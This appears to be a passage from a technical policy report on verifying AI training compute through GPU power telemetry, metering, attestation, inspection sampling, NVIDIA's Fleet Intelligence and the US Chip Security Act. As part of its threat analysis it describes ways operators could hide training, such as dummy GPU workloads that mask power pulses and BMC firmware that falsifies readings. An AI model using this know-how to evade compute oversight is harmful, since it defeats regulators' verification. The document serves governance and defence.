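Operators also have a legitimate reason to smooth their power draw, because large synchronized swings can destabilize the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a GB200 cluster whose engineers wrote software to run dummy calculations whenever the real work pauses. The software can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, and it removed the visible training pulses at the scale of a whole region while slowing the work by less than 3%. This makes training harder to detect with the facility-level detector of Kimpson and colleagues, which tracks those pulses. If an operator smooths power with a battery instead, a meter between the battery and the GPUs can still record the pulses, but dummy calculations run inside the GPU, so moving the meter doesn't help. A sensitive detector might still find a weak rhythm. Because the software keeps power high, it can't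 make a busy GPU look idle.

An operator could also report true power readings live and falsify only utilization or identity. Every power check would then correctly pass. The verifier could use the accurate power data to recognize the workload, as it could with a current probe, but the data would not help it identify which GPU was running the workload.

### Which meters count as independent

Servers already measure their own input power, so their readings seem an easy source for M. In the GB200 cluster, a chip in each rack's power supply samples voltage and current, a processor in the supply averages the result over one second, and the operator's systems log it every few seconds. The readings were consistently higher than those from an oscilloscope on the same rack, perhaps because the makers would rather overstate power than understate it. The engineers found that the 70th percentile of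 each minute's readings agreed best with separate sensors on the power panels. A verifier who adopted that correction would be relying on the operator for both the data and the choice of statistic.

Who controls the power-supply reading matters more here than how accurate it is. A server's power-supply readings normally leave the machine through the BMC, often over IPMI, an older standard for querying it. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) shows that such a reading can be informative. When one GPU in a node was working, node power rose by 349 W and the GPU's own figure by 270 W, with the remaining 80 W or so going to the host. But software on the BMC that reports a GPU drawing 700 W as drawing 100 W can also subtract 600 W from the power-supply reading, which would make D zero. The power-supply reading is therefore a useful check on tampering in the GPU's firmware or on the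 sideband link, but not in the BMC.

Rack power distribution units, the metered power strips that feed a rack, are outside the server and don't depend on its BMC. But the operator owns them, and they usually report over the operator's network. Even units that haven't been tampered with may disagree with other meters. Richart and colleagues' rack units showed an average of 274 kW during a benchmark run in 2024, and meters on the supply rails showed 292 kW in a similar run in 2025. The difference, about 219 W for each of the 80 nodes, arose partly because the rail meters also covered extra fans and network equipment, and partly from differences in sampling.

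| Measurement | What it shares with the GPU power reading | Independent of it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU energy counter, or NVML | GPU's sensor and firmware | No |
| Power-supply reading from the BMC | BMC | Only if the BMC is honest |
| Operator's rack power unit | Operator's staff and network | Only against tampering confined to the server |
| Verifier's sealed meter on the server's supply | Nothing the operator controls | Yes |
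| Electricity company's meter | Nothing, if the company is honest | Yes, but only for the whole site |

The only independent meter most sites already have is the electricity company's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify international AI agreements, notes that using this meter requires the company's cooperation and that an operator can generate power off the grid. The meter is also too coarse for cross-checking GPU telemetry, since a hundred H100s draw about 100 kW, a load with no distinctive signature from outside.

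That leaves the verifier's own meter, which has to authenticate its readings and cover every supply cable. The H100 node in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* had four power supplies. Metering only three would make M too low, which could hide a false GPU reading.

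## Which operators it must withstand, and what installed hardware supports

How much protection GPU readings need depends on what the operator can do, what it would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. Putting a sealed meter on every supply cable would make sense if the operator were a government hiding a forbidden training run, but it would be excessive for a cloud company that might understate its computing to avoid a reporting duty.

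### Three kinds of operator

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides adversaries into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack software, by modifying weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads or exploiting mistakes in license checks. Well-resourced non-state actors operate in permissive jurisdictions and can also attack some hardware, for example by working out a chip's secret key from its power use. Nation-states can open a chip in a laboratory, probe its wiring and edit its circuits, and may be able to plant a backdoor in a whole production run.

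The survey uses these tiers to assess mechanisms inside chips, not sideband readings. For telemetry, they suggest roughly the following:

| Operator | Plain readings | Authenticated readings | Authenticated readings with seals and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial actor | Enough only as a declaration to compare with other records | Probably enough, if the operator can't change the controller's software | Worthwhile for the largest developers |
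| Well-resourced non-state actor | Not enough | Not enough, because the actor could steal keys or alter sensors | Probably enough where inspectors can get in |
| Nation-state | Not enough | Not enough | Likely to expose widespread tampering, but not every altered server |

The law is the main deterrent to a company falsifying plain readings, since an employee might disclose it and a regulator could compare the readings with electricity bills. Plain readings would still add to current practice. According to the survey, the EU's AI Act, the US reporting rules of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers to report their own computing figures.

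Once authentication protects the link, a commercial operator's best remaining target is firmware. According to the survey, commercial evasion is manageable with signed firmware and secure boot. The H100 already has these in some form, but the controller needs them too.

These tiers describe operators' likely behavior more than their abilities. The largest AI companies design their own servers and employ specialists who could alter a GPU's power sensing, but they have a lot to lose if they are caught cheating. If a company's government wanted it to cheat, fines and whistleblowers would deter it much less, and the verifier should treat the company as part of the state.

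Authentication alone wouldn't stop a well-resourced non-state actor, who can work on the hardware undisturbed. The H100's protections are meant for cloud customers who share a machine, and a RAND report quoted in the survey says they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Seals and inspections would help, but inspectors may have no right of entry in a permissive jurisdiction. The verifier might then need an enclosure that automatically erases the GPU's key if someone tampers with it.

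The survey argues that attacks on individual chips don't scale for nation-states. If a laboratory could open and probe one GPU a day (an assumed figure), ten laboratories would need almost three years to attack 10,000. But this argument applies only to attacks inside the chip. Altering power sensors on the circuit board is ordinary bench work, and at an assumed hour per board, 20 technicians could alter 10,000 boards in about three months. Defending against a state therefore also requires sealing and inspecting the board.

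According to the survey, a compromised supply chain is the more serious threat from states. A GPU with a factory backdoor could sign false readings with a valid key, and its seals would be intact because nobody had opened it. The problem is worse if a state makes its own accelerators, since it could then also control their firmware and identity keys. A verifier would have to rely mainly on its own meters.

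### Catching widespread tampering

Against states, the survey recommends the standard used in nuclear safeguards, which is that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find later. This is much easier to achieve than preventing tampering on every server. If inspectors choose servers at random, their chance of finding at least one altered server is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of servers the operator has altered and n is the number inspected.

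At a site with 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, inspecting 30 servers gives a 96% chance of finding at least one altered server if the operator has altered 125. For a 95% chance, inspectors need to check about 275 servers if 12 are altered, and 1,188 if only one is. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize tampering. If they recognize it only half the time and 125 servers are altered, 30 inspections give about a 79% chance of detecting it, and they need about 60 to get back to 95%.

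Sampling therefore suits a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of GPUs. It suits export controls less well, because every smuggled chip is a violation.

Inspectors who open a few servers may miss software tampering if the operator has restored the original BMC firmware before the visit. Attestation at unpredictable times is more useful here, provided that it covers the controller as well as the GPU. If physical inspections happen only once a year, inspectors might also discover tampering only after the operator has trained the model.

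### Which NVIDIA products support SPDM

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the products that support SPDM over MCTP, which a BMC would use to check a component's identity over a sideband link. They are the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network chips, the BlueField-3 network processor, the NVLink 6 chip for connecting GPUs, and NVIDIA's external root of trust, a separate security chip that attests to another component's firmware.

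The list covers only networking products, so GPUs may support SPDM even though they aren't on it. A listed product may still be unable to protect telemetry, because the standard the list cites covers only SPDM's own messages.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have much of what they would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, again drawing on RAND, describes keys that the manufacturer fuses into the H100, a startup process that checks signed firmware, and attestation reports that a protected program on the main processor can verify. In the GPU's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the cloud provider, NVIDIA's driver also sets up an SPDM session between the host and the GPU over PCIe, but the BMC is not part of it.

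Ordinary telemetry over the sideband link appears to lack this protection, since OpenBMC's driver doesn't check a key or signature. The driver's test log shows a GB200, which belongs to the Blackwell generation. Blackwell GPUs can sign evidence about their firmware, so the same GPU can prove what firmware it runs and then send an unprotected power reading. A verifier who wanted authenticated readings would need NVIDIA to confirm, for each model, whether the GPU accepts SPDM sessions over SMBus, I3C or USB, and whether it will answer telemetry requests inside them.

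### What Fleet Intelligence collects and signs

NVIDIA already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects telemetry and checks GPUs' firmware without using the BMC. Announcing the service in December 2025, NVIDIA described it as optional and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. The operator installs an open-source software agent on the host computer. According to NVIDIA, the agent only reads data and doesn't change the machine's configuration. It streams the readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the operator can see which GPUs are overheating, failing or idle.

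According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects data on power, energy, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, tensor-core activity, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink, along with each GPU's serial number and the host's public and private network addresses. The data includes equivalents of all nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training. If the agent samples them often enough, the data might be enough to tell which of an honest operator's GPUs are training models, although NVIDIA says it collects the data for maintenance, performance and planning.

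The integrity check is separate from the telemetry:

1. The agent requests measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates that trace back to NVIDIA.
2. The agent sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service.
3. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA produces for each firmware build.
4. The operator sees a pass or fail in its dashboard.

The check runs daily or on demand. NVIDIA describes signatures on these measurements but not on the power, temperature or utilization readings. A GPU could therefore pass the check while software on the host sent false telemetry to the cloud. Because the measurements come from the GPU, they also don't show whether the agent is genuine. The agent's energy counter resets whenever the operator reloads the driver, so it can't be a permanent record of the GPU's work.

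Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers attestation only on the last two. It therefore has only unsigned data about Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, even though the H100 contains a root of trust.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which by then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The requirement is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces US export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location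 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no start date, list of chip models or penalty for operators who decline.

The requirement could work reasonably well on commercial operators because they want to buy more GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval. An operator that already has all the GPUs it needs and has decided to hide what they do has no such reason to send accurate data.

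### Firmware updates, new chips and the wait for them

Some of the missing protections could probably come in a firmware update, and others need new hardware.

| Change | Possible through firmware? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated readings over the sideband link | Probably, on GPUs that can already sign measurements | The GPU has a key and can sign with it |
| More activity counters on that link | Probably | The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses, and PCIe and NVLink traffic |
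| Regular license checks | Possibly, in a weaker form | Small processors inside existing GPUs might run them |
| Counters that survive a power cut | Only where the board has suitable storage and backup power | The GPU must save its latest count as the power fails |
| Power sensing inside the GPU package | Not where the sensors are on the circuit board | Firmware can't move a sensor |
| Off-switches throughout the chip | No | They are part of the chip's circuits |

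The manufacturer would have to sign most of these firmware changes, and operators would have to install them. Attestation could show the verifier which GPUs had the new version, but a flaw in the firmware could undo every protection that depends on that firmware.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that GPUs with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to develop and to displace older chips. If a manufacturer began work in December 2026, that would happen between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites another estimate, by Aarne and other colleagues, of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. The two estimates share an author, so their agreement is only weak support for either.

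In the meantime, an operator would have both kinds of GPU and could use the older ones for anything it wanted to hide. The verifier would need to track those older GPUs until they were too slow or too few to matter. Waiting also carries a political risk. Governments can demand changes to AI chips partly because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and according to the survey, that concentration may end before the development work does.

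### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of security mechanism for exported AI chips. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, after reports that smugglers were taking restricted chips to China (Reuters, 2025). The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed.

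Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version from March 2026, which may differ from the final text. It gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, as far as practicable. It can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the examples include periodic on-site audits or inventories. Drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. ("Attestation" here presumably means a company's formal statement, not signed evidence from a GPU.)

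None of the provisions that Rehman quotes requires power, utilization or any other workload telemetry. A location rule requires only evidence of where a chip is, and if the Commerce Department chose inspections, a company could comply without sending any telemetry. Fleet Intelligence collects both location and workload data, but that is NVIDIA's design and not a consequence of the Act.

A location rule could still help a later telemetry rule. GPU makers who adopted timed location checks would need working identity keys and a service to check the signatures, which authenticated telemetry also needs. The March text also calls for a rule requiring reports to the Commerce Department of evidence of tampering, including attempts to "spoof" or "falsify" a security mechanism. A telemetry rule could include the same requirement.

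Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman argues for random or very short-notice visits instead. Stronger mechanisms could also take a long time, since the March text gives the Commerce Department two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, and lets the department decide whether to require them at all.

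In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the requirements, says that NVIDIA had already described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes exist on the H100.

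Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it more believable. NVIDIA can hardly argue that it can't check the identity and location of its GPUs while making customers use a tool for that purpose. The requirement doesn't show whether the tool would withstand a determined smuggler. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, favors timed location checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It judges the cost feasible but warns that the approach's significant limitations have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers, and the method can't show who is using a chip.

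CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers that check locations, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that standard, since NVIDIA both sells the GPUs and runs the service that verifies them.

Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the GPU could connect. Depending on how the bill defined that check, the GPU might need a mechanism that stops it from working without permission, which the Chip Security Act does not require.
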